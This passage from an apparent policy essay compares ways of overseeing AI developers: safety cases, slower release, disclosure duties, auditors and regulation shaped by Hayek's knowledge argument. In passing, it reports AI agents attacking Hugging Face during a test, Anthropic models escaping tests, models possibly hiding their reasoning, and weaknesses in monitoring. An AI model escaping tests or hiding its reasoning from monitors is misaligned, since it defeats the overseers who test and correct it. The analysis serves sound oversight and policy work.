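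Much of the evidence for these four layers of protection depends on the last claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, clean test results and a clean record inside the company are both less reassuring. Just as one flock of birds can disable both of a plane's engines, a single cause could defeat several safeguards at once.

A safety case can also become a ritual, as Power feared audits would. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He also criticised the independent adviser who was supposed to check the safety case. An overseer who reads safety cases therefore needs enough technical staff to recognise a poor one, and the authority to reject it.

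### Slower release

Downer credits the safety of airliners largely to manufacturers who change their designs little and learn from long service. AI developers could imitate this by releasing models to a few users first and leaving more time between versions. This approach assumes that tests leave much undecided (Premise 1) and relies on experience to settle some of it. The knowledge gained from that experience is also new to the developer.

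In 2019, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, over about nine months. It watched for misuse and reported no strong evidence of any. This result is encouraging but proves little, because GPT-2 could do much less than current models.

A small first release can reduce the number of failures that occur while engineers fix a fault. Suppose a model would perform 100 million tasks a day at full release and fails dangerously in one task per million, and someone who can act on these failures notices one in a hundred. On average, 100 failures will occur before anyone discovers the problem, whatever the size of the release. This takes one day at full release and 100 days if the company begins with 1 percent of its users. If engineers need another ten days to fix the fault, 1,000 more failures will occur at full release, compared with ten at 1 percent.

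A slow release limits the harm done while people work out what to do, but it doesn't make each failure easier to notice, as better reporting does. If people noticed one failure in ten instead of one in a hundred, only about ten would occur before they discovered the problem.

Slower release has two serious weaknesses. Competitors may not wait, so a company that does could lose customers without any benefit. Slower release also does not protect anyone from what models do before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and Anthropic's models escaped from tests too. Amodei's proposal in September went further than slow release by asking companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The METR study that found Anthropic moving twice as fast covered the weeks around his appeal.

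### What the knowledge gap implies for regulation

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that developers know more than officials. Some take it as a reason to avoid detailed regulation. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic form of this argument in 1945, writing that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places and that no central authority can collect it all. Officials who try to direct what they understand poorly will often make things worse. AI also changes faster than legislatures act. For example, a 2025 law that judged models by their SWE-bench Verified scores would have relied on a test that OpenAI rejected in 2026. Officials who need the largest companies' help to write the rules may also write rules that suit those companies.

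Others see the knowledge gap as a reason to build up public expertise. They argue that the government's ignorance is partly its own choice and that leaving oversight to developers will prolong it. Developers' knowledge is also of little use to the public when developers profit from keeping quiet. CNBC reports that critics compare the current arrangement to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. Tom's Hardware reports that some opponents of private AI auditors point to conflicts of interest in accountancy and think only state regulation will be enough.

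Hayek's argument is strong against officials who want to prescribe how to train a model or which test to use. It has little force against a duty to report that an AI agent has entered a government portal, because that duty moves knowledge to the people who need it. Hiring more experts does not stop a detailed rule from going out of date. A government can therefore accept much of both Hayek's argument and the case for hiring experts by writing few technical rules and employing many technical staff.

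The two camps would still disagree about what those people should be allowed to do when a developer fails to convince them. Someone who expects officials to be wrong most of the time will want them to publish their doubts and leave the decision to the company, while someone who worries more about a catastrophe will want officials to have Kelsey's power to withhold approval. Better evidence about what regulators can learn would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because it also depends on how harmful a delay would be and how bad an accident might be.

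### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Position on Downer's premises | Knowledge it can transfer | Results by late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties and powers | Rejects Premise 3 where the obstacle is secrecy | Concealed | EU powers only months old | Officials must know what to ask, and developers must have noticed the problem |
| State testing bodies | Reject Premise 3 | How models behave, learned by hands-on testing | Safeguards that testers could get round | In Britain, access depends on companies' consent |
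| Outside auditors | Accept delegation, but not to the developer's own staff | Concealed, and some mismatched salience through interviews | Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration | The developer usually chooses them and may pay them |
| Embedded evaluators | Accept Premise 2 and try to overcome Premise 3 | The same, plus what people learn by watching and working alongside staff | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | The company controls access, and evaluators cannot stop a release |
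| Safety cases | Deny that a critic needs the developer's closeness | Whatever the developer can put into words | METR found Anthropic's argument of February 2026 inadequate | Can become a paperwork exercise |
| Slower release | Accepts Premise 1 and relies more on experience | New knowledge from use | Little beyond early trials such as GPT-2 | Competition, and harm that occurs before release |
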